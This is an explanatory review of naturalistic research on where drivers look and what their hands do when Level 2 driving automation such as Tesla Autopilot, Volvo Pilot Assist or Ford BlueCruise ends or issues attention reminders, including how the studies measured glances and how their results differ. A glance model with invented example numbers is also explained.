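# Where drivers look and what their hands do when partial driving automation ends or asks for attention

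## How partial automation ends and how it asks for attention

Partial driving automation steers a passenger car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road and stepping in. SAE International, an engineering body, classifies it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are all Level 2 systems. Researchers have fitted such cars with cameras and lent them to volunteers for weeks at a time, recording where drivers look and what their hands do when the automation switches off or an alert prompts them to pay attention. It is less clear from the recordings whether the drivers are supervising the system or have only learned how to silence its alerts.

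### What the system does and what it leaves to the driver

A Level 2 system combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) with lane centering. ACC holds a set speed and following distance, slowing behind a slower vehicle and speeding up again once the lane clears, but it does not steer. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The typical setting for a Level 2 system, according to SAE Update (2022), is free-flowing traffic on an interstate-type road in fair weather.

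The combination is now common. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a study of 2023-model vehicles from makers that account for 80% of the US passenger fleet. In that study, which left out Tesla, 54% of the vehicles had lane centering and 68% had ACC.

The driver remains responsible for everything else. SAE's chart of the levels, reprinted in SAE Update, states, "You must constantly supervise these support features." The driver has to notice hazards, respond to them, and take over when the automation fails, which can happen in ways that are hard to predict from the driver's seat. For instance, Ford designed its ACC so that above 65 mph it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told NTSB it feared that false alarms would make the car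 brake hard for a sign or a bridge abutment. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit, and a driver who has watched the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for an hour has no reason to suspect it.

In a hands-on system, the driver must keep hold of the wheel even while the car steers. Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist worked this way in the versions that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, covered in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Super Cruise and BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions, but all their other duties remain, including watching the road.

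The Ford Mustang Mach-E has both a hands-on and a hands-free mode. The hands-on mode is available on any road with suitable lanes and visible markings. The hands-free mode is available only on selected, closely mapped highways at up to 80 mph, and the car drops back to hands-on mode if the driver accelerates past that speed.

### The ways it ends

A disengagement is the automation switching off, fully or in part. Many researchers also use the word for the driver. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, apply it to distraction, drowsiness and inattention. "Inattention" is a plainer word for all of these, and keeping it separate from "disengagement" matters when the question is whether one led to the other.

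Many disengagements are driver-initiated, meaning the driver causes them by braking, steering or pressing a control. In a system-initiated disengagement, the car prompts the driver to take back control. This may happen because the driver has ignored a series of alerts or because the road no longer suits the system. BlueCruise, for example, needs visible lines on both sides of the lane, and NTSB notes that a closed or narrowed lane will usually end or restrict its hands-free mode.

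Either way, the car may return to fully manual driving, or it may drop to ACC, which still controls speed but doesn't steer. The change to ACC is subtler because the car still slows for traffic and feels assisted. Data sets can combine the two outcomes. For example, Mueller and colleagues' "Autopilot off" category covers both manual driving and driving with ACC alone.

The same steering movement has different effects in different cars. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes a test on a straight road in which the driver eases the car to within 30 centimeters of the lane line, holds it there for at least five seconds, and lets go. IIHS found that lane centering stayed on throughout in the Ford and Nissan systems, while the Tesla and General Motors systems stopped steering. The Tesla driver then had to switch the function back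 on, whereas the General Motors system could resume by itself, sometimes after a lag, once the driver had returned the car to the center of the lane and stopped steering. Because edging away from a truck can therefore end the automation in one car but not in another, counts of driver-initiated disengagements reflect the design as well as the driver.

### How a car infers attention

Current driver monitoring systems measure only the driver's behavior, using steering torque, touch on the wheel, a camera, or some mix of these. Mueller and colleagues point out that no car on the market can determine what its driver is thinking.

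Measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, is cheap because power steering needs the sensor anyway. But a relaxed grip produces almost no torque. *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks* (2023) describes how a driver who has never let go then receives an alert to put both hands back on the wheel. The signal is also noisy. *Development and Validation of Hands-off Detection Function for Steering Wheel* (2025) calls the traditional torque method less accurate and proposes correcting for the inertia and damping of the wheel and column, with a threshold that varies with the condition of the road.

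A torque sensor can also register hands when there are none on the wheel, because it responds to force from any source. Some of the drivers Mueller and colleagues filmed used a knee. IIHS testers strap an ankle weight to the rim to see whether the system registers it as a hand. If the weight switches the automation off, they move it or make it lighter. The procedure shows that in some cars a small force on the wheel satisfies the reminder and a larger one ends the automation.

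Touch sensing avoids the problem of the relaxed grip. A mat under the wheel's surface detects the change in capacitance, the capacity to hold electric charge, when a hand comes near or touches the wheel. Kudale and Zhou (2026), in *Concepts for Steering Wheel Hands-off-detection*, a master's thesis written with Volvo Cars, list gloves, moisture, temperature, hand placement, metal objects and attachments as sources of interference. Hyundai's owner's manual page *Steering Wheel Grip Sensor* warns that the sensor may miss a driver's hands if the driver wears gloves or if the wheel is wet or has a cover on it. Detecting contact also provides limited information about the driver, since two fingers resting on the rim count as contact wherever the driver is looking.

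A camera aimed at the driver's face gauges attention more directly by estimating the direction of the head or eyes, but it cannot establish what the driver sees. When NTSB investigators had a man look at a phone he was holding at the top of the steering wheel, the Mach-E's monitor classified his gaze as directed at the windshield. A view of the face also doesn't show what the hands are holding, so IIHS wants cars to monitor the eyes, the head and the hands. None of the 14 systems on its ratings page, *partial automation safeguards*, from model years 2021 to 2024, earned a "good" for driver monitoring. The two Ford systems rated highest, with "acceptable".

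When the monitor detects too little of the required behavior for too long, the car issues an attention reminder. A hands-on reminder prompts the driver to hold or turn the wheel, and an eyes-on reminder prompts them to look at the road. If the driver doesn't respond, the alerts escalate, usually from a message or light to a sound and then perhaps a vibration. Mueller and colleagues explain that designers start gently partly to avoid annoying people and partly because a startled driver might swerve or brake hard. The sound follows because a driver who is looking elsewhere won't see a message on a screen.

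In the last stage of escalation, some cars slow down, call for help, and lock the driver out of the automation, usually for the rest of the trip. Tesla's sequence runs from a silent flashing light to a slowdown and lockout. Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021), in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, recommended similar escalation, and IIHS has since set time limits for it. To earn the top rating, a car must alert the driver through two senses within 10 seconds of the driver looking down with hands off the wheel, add a third sense or start slowing down within 20 seconds, and start slowing down within 35 seconds in any case.

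Any sequence of attention alerts has a delay before the first alert and some input that resets the sequence, and drivers can learn both. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which people developed a sense of when the first reminder would come after fairly brief exposure.

### From video to numbers

Most of the evidence on the moments when partial automation ends or asks for attention comes from naturalistic studies, which record people driving where and when they like with no experimenter present. In Mueller and colleagues' study, for example, fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Cameras covered the driver's face, the driver's seat area, the central display and the road ahead, while a recorder logged the car's internal data, including whether Autopilot was on.

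Trained annotators then reviewed the video around each reminder frame by frame, with 30 frames for each second of video. For each frame, they marked where the driver was looking, how many hands were on the wheel, and whether the driver was doing a secondary task, such as using a phone or eating. A second annotator checked a random 30% of the clips. A glance is an unbroken run of frames in which the driver's eyes stay on one area. Researchers can also use the frames to calculate the share of time spent looking at each area or the delay before a hand reaches the wheel.

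Each clip began 10 seconds before the first alert and ended 10 seconds after the last. Studies of disengagements and reminders commonly use windows of about this length, which make the periods before and after comparable. Ten seconds is enough to show whether a driver immediately lets go of the wheel, but not whether renewed attention lasts a minute. When reminders came in quick succession, the team had to measure over the even shorter gaps between them.

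In the hand coding, any touch counted as a hand on the wheel, however little control it gave, because even a resting hand may move the wheel enough to stop the alerts. Usable glance data were missing from about a third of the clips in which the first alert sufficed (1,229 of 3,786) and from more than half of those with escalated alerts (42 of 72), the episodes that look most worrying. Darkness and sunglasses caused most of these gaps.

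Studies define "on-road" glances differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues counted looks at the forward road, the side windows and all the mirrors as on-road, and looks down or over the shoulder as off-road. They coded the central display separately because the Model 3 shows speed, map, entertainment and attention reminders on one screen, and annotators could not reliably tell whether a driver was checking the speed or choosing a song. Other teams count only the view through the windshield as "road" and code mirrors separately. Ford's monitor also treats only looks through the windshield as attentive, so a look out of the side window before a lane change counts as inattentive. An on-road share of 75% in one study and 70% in another may therefore describe identical driving. Changes within a single study are easier to interpret, although a driver who reads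 an alert on the display as intended has still looked away from the road.

### Supervising the car or satisfying the alert

If drivers who respond to reminders are supervising and lapse only occasionally, their renewed attention should outlast the alert. They should keep their eyes on the road, leave the phone down and, in a hands-on system, keep their hands on the wheel. With experience, they should learn what the system requires, so that first reminders become rarer.

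If drivers are only doing what stops the alert, they should give the smallest input the monitor accepts and go straight back to whatever they were doing. As they learn the timing, first reminders should become more frequent, because drivers let the timer run out repeatedly, and escalated reminders should become rarer, because drivers want to avoid the loud tone or the lockout. Mueller and colleagues proposed a similar hypothesis, that lapses would become more frequent but shorter with exposure. A brief look at the road or touch of the wheel that satisfies the monitor without restoring attention to driving is called check behavior.

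Some of the most quoted measures do not show which of these two accounts is right. A drop in escalated alerts fits both, and so does a quick response, because an attentive driver notices the alert early and a practiced one is waiting for it. The useful evidence is the trend in first reminders and what drivers do after the alert stops.

Where the monitor relies on steering torque, a reminder does not necessarily mean that the driver was inattentive. A driver watching the road closely with both hands in the lap may get a reminder, nudge the wheel and let go again, and the hand data would look the same as for someone reading messages. Another driver may hold the wheel too lightly for the sensor to register. In about half of the clips where the first alert sufficed, Mueller and colleagues saw at least one hand on the wheel before the alert began. Such reminders could become more frequent as drivers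 relax into the system, even if their attention does not decline. Researchers therefore need data on glances and secondary tasks from the same seconds to tell whether it has. Eyes-on reminders make glance data harder to interpret, because a look at the road resets the monitor. The length of that look matters a good deal, since Ford's gaze timer can restart after a forward look of 0.2 seconds.

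## Eyes and hands while the system is running

Drivers' behavior around a disengagement or a reminder is hard to interpret without knowing how they behave the rest of the time the system is on. A driver who is looking away two seconds before an alert may be having a lapse, or may be doing what they usually do with the system on. Several naturalistic studies recorded this routine driving, and some followed the same people for a month or more. The studies that timed glances all found that drivers look away from the road for longer at a time when partial automation is running. Researchers disagree about whether drivers also take up more secondary tasks, and about whether they become less attentive over weeks of use.

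### Longer looks away

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten commuters who each drove a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy stretch of interstate, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances and longer clusters of off-road glances, meaning several looks away in close succession. An average doesn't show these long looks, which Gaspar and Carney called "outliers", so a driver who watches the road most of the time can still miss the car ahead braking.

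*Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways* (Anderson, Glaser and Klauer, 2024) examines driving on surface streets, which have intersections, driveways and crosswalks, rather than on interstates. It uses 771 segments of 30 seconds each from recordings of 12 Tesla owners driving their own cars around Washington, DC. ACC and lane centering were both on in 439 segments and both off in the other 332. The cars did not monitor gaze, so no eyes-on reminder could have influenced where the drivers looked.

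The team counted off-road glances in two ways. The narrow definition counted only the view straight ahead as road, and drivers looked away for 6.88 of the 30 seconds with the automation on, against 4.58 seconds with it off. The broader definition also counted mirrors, side windows and the instrument cluster as road, which reduced the figures to 3.94 and 2.05 seconds. The difference between automation on and off is about two seconds under both definitions, so extra mirror checks don't explain it. Under the narrow definition, the longest single look away in each segment averaged 1.79 seconds with the automation on and 1.12 with it off. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research that found that looking away for more than two seconds out of six doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Both averages are below two seconds, but the longest look could still have exceeded two seconds in many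 segments with the automation on.

The gap nearly disappeared in segments that ended in a turn. In manual driving, the owners looked away less often when heading straight through an intersection than on open road. With the automation on, they still adapted to the road by looking away less, but only when they were about to turn.

Their hands showed the same pattern more strongly. On road without an intersection, the team coded the hands as off the wheel in 83% of segments with the automation on and 46% with it off. In turns the difference reversed, to 16% with the automation on and 34% with it off. The coders counted a driver steering with only the fingers or a wrist as "off", which helps explain the 46%. Mueller and colleagues counted any touch as "on", so the two studies' hands-off figures are not comparable.

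These drivers looked away for longer with automation on, but they did secondary tasks about as often, at least for the tasks counted. Coders found 185 in the 439 automated segments and 132 in the 332 manual ones. The odds ratio of 1.15 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.55) is compatible with no difference. The count covered conversation, phones and the car's controls, but not eating or grooming.

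*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) suggests how that can happen. It analyzed logs from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz company cars, which recorded every touch on the center screen while a camera behind the steering wheel timed the driver's looks at it. The team counted touches no more than ten seconds apart as one sequence. After discarding sequences with a passenger aboard, a stationary car or faulty data, they had 10,139, of which 770 took place with ACC alone and 714 with ACC and lane centering together. The driver was already using the screen in every sequence, so the study compares looks made during the same kind of activity.

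The average look at the screen was 12% longer with ACC than in manual driving, and 20% longer with ACC and lane centering together. The odds that a sequence included at least one look of more than two seconds were 2.7 times as high with ACC as in manual driving, and 3.6 times as high with both functions. Odds ratios of that size can mislead when the event is common. The model's coefficients correspond to a probability of roughly 28% in manual driving, 51% with ACC and 59% with both functions, so the probability about doubled. Longer sequences also leave more time for a long look, so the 20% increase in average look length is the more reliable figure.

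Drivers still took the road into account when they used the screen. In curves above 100 km/h (62 mph), their looks at the screen were 47% longer with lane centering than with ACC alone, which makes sense if drivers know which function does the steering. They were also more likely to use the more absorbing parts of the screen during assisted driving. The odds of touching a map were 2.3 times as high with both functions on, while the odds of pressing an ordinary button did not change.

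Ebel and colleagues could not tell individual drivers apart. All the drivers were employees who knew the cars well and held a special license for prototypes, and some of the trips were test drives. The team also excluded any sequence in which the level of automation changed, so the data do not cover disengagements.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

Researchers have to record the same drivers over time to find out whether such habits grow. IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent 2017 Volvo S90 sedans to Boston-area volunteers for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a hands-on system with a torque sensor. Drivers could choose to use Pilot Assist, ACC alone or neither.

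*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) originally reported that, after a month, the first ten drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention with Pilot Assist as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. IIHS later found errors in the video coding, recoded all the video, and raised these figures to more than 3 times and 17 times. It also dropped a second group, who had driven Range Rovers, because their video had not gone through the same checks. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues published the corrected analysis in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). With ACC alone, the drivers were no less attentive than in manual driving.

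*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the same ten drivers together with 19 new ones and gave the amounts behind the ratio of 17. The original ten had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. But there was only about one hour of usable highway video of them with Pilot Assist on in those last two weeks, so the 6.2% amounts to less than four minutes. The confidence interval around the ratio of 17 runs from about 3 to 88.

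IIHS's correction notice describes the ratio of 17 as comparing the end of the month with the beginning, but in the reanalysis it compares Pilot Assist with manual driving during the last two weeks. In the reanalysis, the increase over the drivers' own first two weeks with Pilot Assist is nearer tenfold. Hands-off driving clearly rose among these ten people, but the size of the increase is unknown.

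The 19 new drivers came later because the trial ran until 2019. During the trial, Volvo's dealers updated the cars' software twice at routine service visits. The first update kept lane centering on in tunnels, in curves and past exits where it had dropped out. The second made the hands-on reminder more insistent, with an icon that turned from amber to red and tones that grew more urgent. Reagan and colleagues therefore split the drivers into three groups. The table shows each group's hours with Pilot Assist and the share of time its drivers spent on secondary tasks that occupy the hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. Each cell gives weeks 1 and 2 first, then weeks 3 and 4.

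| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Secondary tasks, manual driving | Secondary tasks, Pilot Assist | Both hands off, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten drivers, before the updates | 1.6, then 1.0 | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 0.5%, then 6.2% |
| B: ten drivers, after the steering update | 2.4, then 0.6 | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 0.1%, then 0.0% |
| C: nine drivers, after both updates | 18.0, then 7.9 | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

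Groups A and B at first did fewer secondary tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, but later did more. This pattern is consistent with drivers becoming less cautious as they got used to the system. However, group B's later period included only 0.6 hours of driving. Nearly all of the group's increase came from eating, grooming and similar activities, which rose from 1.1% to 24.0% of Pilot Assist time. That 24.0% is less than nine minutes, so one or two long meals could account for much of the increase.

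Group C, with about 26 hours of Pilot Assist, provides the strongest evidence in the trial, and it shows no drift in the time spent on secondary tasks. Its members spent about a third of their time on these tasks from the start, mostly holding a phone or operating the car's controls. Manipulating a phone, for instance by texting, took up less than 1% of their time with Pilot Assist. Holding a phone occupies one hand, but the driver may still be watching the road, and the trial didn't measure where drivers looked.

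Drivers in group C let go of the wheel for about four seconds at a time in both halves of the month, whereas in group A the average spell grew from 5.4 to 11.1 seconds. Volvo's representatives thought the short spells fitted the aims of the updates, which made the reminder harder to ignore and let drivers steer more without switching off the lane centering. If they are right, the stronger reminder brought hands back to the wheel sooner in the group that was busiest with other things, so those drivers would have complied with the reminder without supervising the system much.

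The trial can't establish that the software updates caused the differences between the groups, as Reagan acknowledged in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The researchers also recruited group C for heavier highway driving, at least 100 miles a week, and its training emphasized the systems' benefits, while the earlier training had stressed their limits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who drive a great deal on roads where the system performs well may relax sooner.

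### Six to eight weeks in Utah

A University of Utah team (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) ran a longer trial for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, and reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. The team lent cars to 30 people who commuted on an interstate and had never used partial automation. Fourteen drove a Tesla, nine a Volvo XC90, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac CT6. The researchers encouraged them to use the automation on the interstate whenever they felt comfortable.

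Unlike in the other studies, the team told the driver not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. Coders compared that control day with another day from the same week in similar weather. On the second day, they separated the stretches driven with automation from those the driver chose to drive manually. They coded 297 hours of video, including 124 hours of automated driving. While they coded behavior, tape covered the part of the monitor that showed whether the automation was on.

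Drivers used the automation for more than 70% of their time on the interstate, and this did not change over the weeks, but the system's warnings became more frequent. The warnings reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in every car except the Cadillac, where they concerned the driver's eyes. Some drivers almost never got a warning, while others got nearly two a minute. Cooper and colleagues describe the latter as treating the warnings as a nuisance to quiet with gentle pressure on the wheel.

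Drivers texted more, and did more secondary tasks overall, with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually. Compared with the control day, however, only listening to the radio rose significantly. Signs of fatigue were also higher with the automation on than in manual driving by choice, but no different from the control day.

Smartphone use and other tasks involving the hands increased over the weeks, whether or not the automation was on. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, and Cooper and colleagues note that this alone could account for its later rise.

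*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) also describes an experiment that the same 30 people took part in before and after their weeks of commuting. A small device on the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a finger-mounted button against the steering wheel. Slower responses indicate that driving is taking more effort, because drivers have less attention to spare for the vibration. Responses were slower with the automation on, although the team had expected them to be faster.

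On a fairly straight interstate, the average response time was 431 milliseconds in manual driving and 476 with the automation on. After six to eight weeks of commuting, the averages were 419 and 439, so the gap had shrunk from 45 milliseconds to 20. On a winding mountain interstate, the gap barely changed, from 48 milliseconds to 45. Strayer and colleagues concluded that drivers paid more attention to driving when the automation was on, and that practice reduced this difference on the straighter road.

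Other explanations are possible. Supervising an unfamiliar system takes effort, and drivers may direct as much of it to the display and controls as to the traffic. A driver whose hand has moved off the wheel also needs slightly longer to press a button against it. Brain recordings from the same drives, which the team used as a second measure of effort and visual attention, showed no significant difference between automated and manual driving. A researcher was also in the car throughout, and few people would reach for a phone in that situation.

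The drivers' own accounts fit the experiment less well. In surveys during the trial, they reported doing more things unrelated to driving when the automation was on and becoming more comfortable letting their minds wander, though they also said they kept monitoring the system.

### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. In Utah, a secondary task meant texting, calling, listening to the radio, navigating or watching video. The coders classed eating, drinking and reaching for things as "fidgeting", and they did not count merely holding a phone as a secondary task. The Utah measure of secondary tasks therefore left out the behaviors that rose most in the Volvo trial, which were eating and grooming in group B and holding a phone in group C. Fidgeting was no more common with the automation on than on the Utah control day, which counts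 against the Volvo result, but that category also included touching one's face.

The Utah team did not report how long glances lasted or how long drivers had their hands off the wheel, so its results do not conflict with those of Gaspar and Carney, Anderson and colleagues, or Ebel and colleagues. Drivers may send just as many texts with the automation on as with it off, but look at the phone for longer each time.

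Drivers also tend to switch the automation on when conditions are easy. The Utah drivers used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. Virginia Tech researchers found much the same preference in Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, where most of the Level 2 driving in 47 cars took place on motorways. Easy conditions also make it easier to read a message, with or without automation. On the Utah control day, when drivers had no automation, they did more secondary tasks than on the stretches they chose to drive manually when automation was available. Using only those stretches as a baseline therefore overstates how much automation increases secondary tasks.

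The control day is also an imperfect match. It included the hard stretches of the commute as well as the easy ones, which should, if anything, have made the automation look worse by comparison. Because the difference was still so small, the Utah result for secondary tasks is more convincing, at least for the tasks on the study's list.

The Volvo trial is much more vulnerable to this problem. Pilot Assist was on for about 7% of the driving in group A, 10% in group B and 35% in group C, so drivers could have used it only on the emptiest roads. Its use also fell in the second half of the month. Reagan and colleagues think some people tried the system cautiously and then gave it up, in which case the later figures would come from the drivers most at ease with it. Some of the apparent drift may therefore be a change in who was using Pilot Assist and where.

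Choice of road is less likely to explain the findings on glances. Ebel and colleagues allowed for speed and curvature, and Anderson and colleagues matched their segments on features such as time of day, although neither could completely rule out differences in traffic. Longer glances are the best-supported part of the baseline because studies found them on interstates and city streets, in Teslas and Mercedes-Benzes, and in both hand-coded video and automatic logs.

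Some of the change over time comes from drivers getting used to the car, since people are careful at first in a borrowed car full of cameras. In the Volvo trial, the odds of a secondary task during manual driving rose by 39% in group A and 53% in group C between the two halves of the month. But familiarity doesn't explain all of the change. In group A, the share of time spent on secondary tasks more than tripled with Pilot Assist but rose by only about 40% without it, and in group B the share fell during manual driving.

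Heavy highway use also explains group C's distraction less well than Reagan and colleagues suggest. The Utah drivers spent at least 40 minutes of every working day on an interstate, or more than three hours a week, and had the automation on for most of that time. If exposure to easy highways were enough to distract drivers a third of the time, the Utah drivers should have shown some of that distraction. Group C had only nine drivers, so it may simply have included several people with a phone habit. Its members also did more secondary tasks than the other two groups when driving manually.

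The rise in warnings is harder to attribute to the car or the road. First reminders also became more frequent over the month in Mueller and colleagues' Tesla study. A control day provides no comparison, because the car issues no reminders to hold the wheel when the driver is steering manually. But all except one of the Utah drivers had cars that monitor torque on the steering wheel, so the trend reflects what they did with their hands, not where they looked.

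## When drivers end the automation themselves

Drivers end partial automation far more often than the car does. Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* reports that the car initiated only 0.5% of the nearly 20,000 Autopilot disengagements MIT recorded. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of everyday drives by 150 people, attributes 92.5% of 1,793 disengagements to the driver. Researchers often call these events takeovers. Most are uneventful, such as when a driver takes the wheel to leave at the next exit or to stop following a slow truck.

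Drivers tend to switch automation on when conditions are easy, which makes it hard to compare supervising the automation with driving manually. Comparing a driver's behavior just before and just after an uneventful takeover removes much of this problem, because the person and the car are the same and the stretch of road is nearly the same. Four MIT researchers, Alberto Morando, Pnina Gershon, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer, used this comparison in three linked studies of Tesla owners on highways. Their recordings came from MIT's Advanced Vehicle Technology study, a long-running naturalistic study of cars with partial automation.

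### Before and after the takeover

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, compared where drivers looked and whether their hands were on the wheel before and after they ended Autopilot. Off-road glances made up 36% of all glances with Autopilot on and 24% after the driver took over. Most of the off-road glances before the takeover went down or to the center stack, the panel of screens and controls in the middle of the dashboard. In 33% of the events, the driver had no hand on the wheel before taking over.

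The fall from 36% to 24% probably understates how much the drivers' attention changed. "Off-road" covers both mirror checks and looks at a phone, and the team later found that drivers made fewer driving-related off-road glances with Autopilot on. If mirror checks became more common after the takeover while the total fell, looks at the lap and the center stack must have fallen by more than 12 percentage points.

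But some of the change comes from what the driver was about to do. Leaving a highway takes more visual attention than staying on it, so the seconds after a takeover are not typical of manual driving. Halfway through a long manual stretch, the same person might look away from the road more than 24% of the time. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem on surface streets by comparing separate automated and manual segments, and they also found that drivers looked away more with the automation on. That effect is therefore fairly certain, but the 12-point difference is a poor estimate of its size.

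The figure for hands is easier to interpret because Autopilot required drivers to keep hold of the wheel. In a third of the events, they were not holding it shortly before they chose to take over. A driver with both hands in the lap can still be watching the road and can end Autopilot with the brake pedal. But the car then stops steering, so the driver has to get a hand to the wheel quickly, which is manageable when the driver has chosen the moment.

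### A jump when the automation comes on

The 2020 comparison starts shortly before the takeover, so it cannot show when the drivers began to look away. The team's conference paper *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021) followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic from when they switched Autopilot on until they switched it off. The researchers coded where the drivers looked and what their hands did around each of those moments and during steady use.

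Immediately after the owners engaged Autopilot, glances down and to the center stack rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. (This 32% is an increase, so it is not comparable to the 33% in the 2020 paper, which is the share of events without a hand on the wheel.) The owners kept up this pattern until shortly before disengagement.

Fatigue and boredom build up over time, so a driver who has just switched on the automation should look away about as much as a manual driver, then for longer or more often over the following minutes. If 16 drivers each changed gradually at their own pace, their average would change gradually too. An average that jumps when the automation is switched on means that many of them changed their behavior at about the same point.

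Fatigue also does not easily explain the end of the period, when the owners changed their behavior again shortly before they turned the automation off. Attention that drops when the system comes on and recovers shortly before it goes off looks more like a decision about how much watching the system needs, although a bored or tired driver can also become more alert for a moment.

The sudden change could have other causes. Drivers may glance at a display to confirm that Autopilot has engaged, but such checks should take only a few seconds, and the new pattern lasted longer. Some drivers may also switch the automation on because they already want to read a message or change the music. Their glances would then change just as abruptly, even though the automation had not made them less attentive. This seems less likely to explain a pattern that persisted throughout the period of use, unless the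 drivers kept finding new things to do.

Fatigue could still add to the initial drop on a drive of several hours, particularly at night. The owners knew their cars, so the study captured a habit they had already formed. People new to partial automation may take days or weeks to reach the same point, as some of Reagan and colleagues' volunteers seemed to do. A driver can become less cautious over a month and also relax as soon as the system comes on during each trip.

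A driver monitoring system that detects only gradual changes, such as increasing drowsiness, would miss a driver who starts looking down as soon as the car starts steering.

### How the glance model works

Percentages of off-road glances reveal little about the order or length of those glances. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) therefore built a model that generates whole sequences of glances, and fitted it to 290 driver-initiated, non-critical disengagements on highways. Morando, Victor and Dozza had earlier studied a related problem in *A reference model for driver attention in automation*, using eye-tracking data from a naturalistic field test.

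The model needs a distribution of glance durations for each area the driver might look at. An average alone describes these durations badly, because they cannot be negative, most are short, and a few are very long. The model also needs a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each possible next area when a glance ends. For example, a driver looking at the road may look next at a mirror or the center stack, and a driver looking at the center stack will usually look back at the road.

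The example below uses invented numbers and only three areas to show how these fit together when Autopilot is on. Each row gives the probabilities for where the driver looks next, followed by the average length of a glance at the current area.

| Current area | Next: road | Next: mirrors or instruments | Next: lap or center stack | Average glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | – | 0.40 | 0.60 | 3.0 s |
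| Mirrors or instruments | 0.90 | – | 0.10 | 0.8 s |
| Lap or center stack | 0.95 | 0.05 | – | 1.5 s |

To simulate a driver, a computer starts with a look at the road and draws its length at random from the road distribution, say 2.4 seconds. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose where the driver looks next. If the number is below 0.40, the driver looks at the mirrors or instruments. Otherwise, the driver looks at the lap or center stack. If the number is 0.71, for example, the driver looks down for a time drawn from the lap distribution, here 2.3 seconds. The next random number, 0.12, is below 0.95, so the driver looks back at the road, this time for 3.1 seconds. A draw of 0.25 then leads to a mirror check of 0.7 seconds. The simulated driver has spent 3.0 of 8.5 seconds looking away from the road. Repeating the procedure thousands of times produces sequences with stable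 long-run averages.

In this example, for every 100 looks at the road, the driver looks about 43 times at the mirrors or instruments and 64 times at the lap or center stack. Multiplying these counts by the average durations gives 300 seconds on the road and about 131 off it, so the driver looks away from the road 30% of the time.

Suppose the same driver now takes over. Looks at the road still average 3.0 seconds, but 70% of them are followed by glances at the mirrors or instruments, which shorten to 0.7 seconds, and only 30% by glances at the lap or center stack, which shorten to 1.0 second. If the other probabilities stay the same, the share of time spent looking off the road falls to 23%, even though the average look at the road is the same length as before.

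Morando and colleagues found the same kind of change in the real data. Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than after the takeover, and drivers looked less often at the mirrors and other driving-related areas. Glances down and to the center stack were the most frequent and the longest off-road glances. Looks at the road lasted about as long in both conditions, so drivers did not make up for their longer looks away.

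With Autopilot on, 22% of glances down and to the center stack lasted more than two seconds. Such a share can grow quickly when the average duration rises only moderately. As a hypothetical example, suppose glance durations follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail. If the average is 1.5 seconds, let the spread be just wide enough for 22% of glances to exceed two seconds. With the same spread and an average of 1.0 second, only about 8% would exceed two seconds, so a 50% increase in the average nearly triples the share of long glances.

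Long glances also matter out of proportion to their number, because a hazard that appears at a random moment is more likely to fall within a long glance than a short one. If the car ahead brakes while this imaginary driver is looking at the lap or center stack, the driver will keep looking there for another 1.1 seconds on average, rather than the 0.75 seconds expected from halving the average glance of 1.5 seconds.

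#### Letting drivers differ

Some drivers contributed more than one of the 290 events, and one owner may habitually look down twice as long as another. Treating every glance as independent would let a few heavily recorded owners dominate the result and make it seem more certain than it is. Morando and colleagues therefore used Bayesian generalized linear mixed models for both the durations and the transitions.

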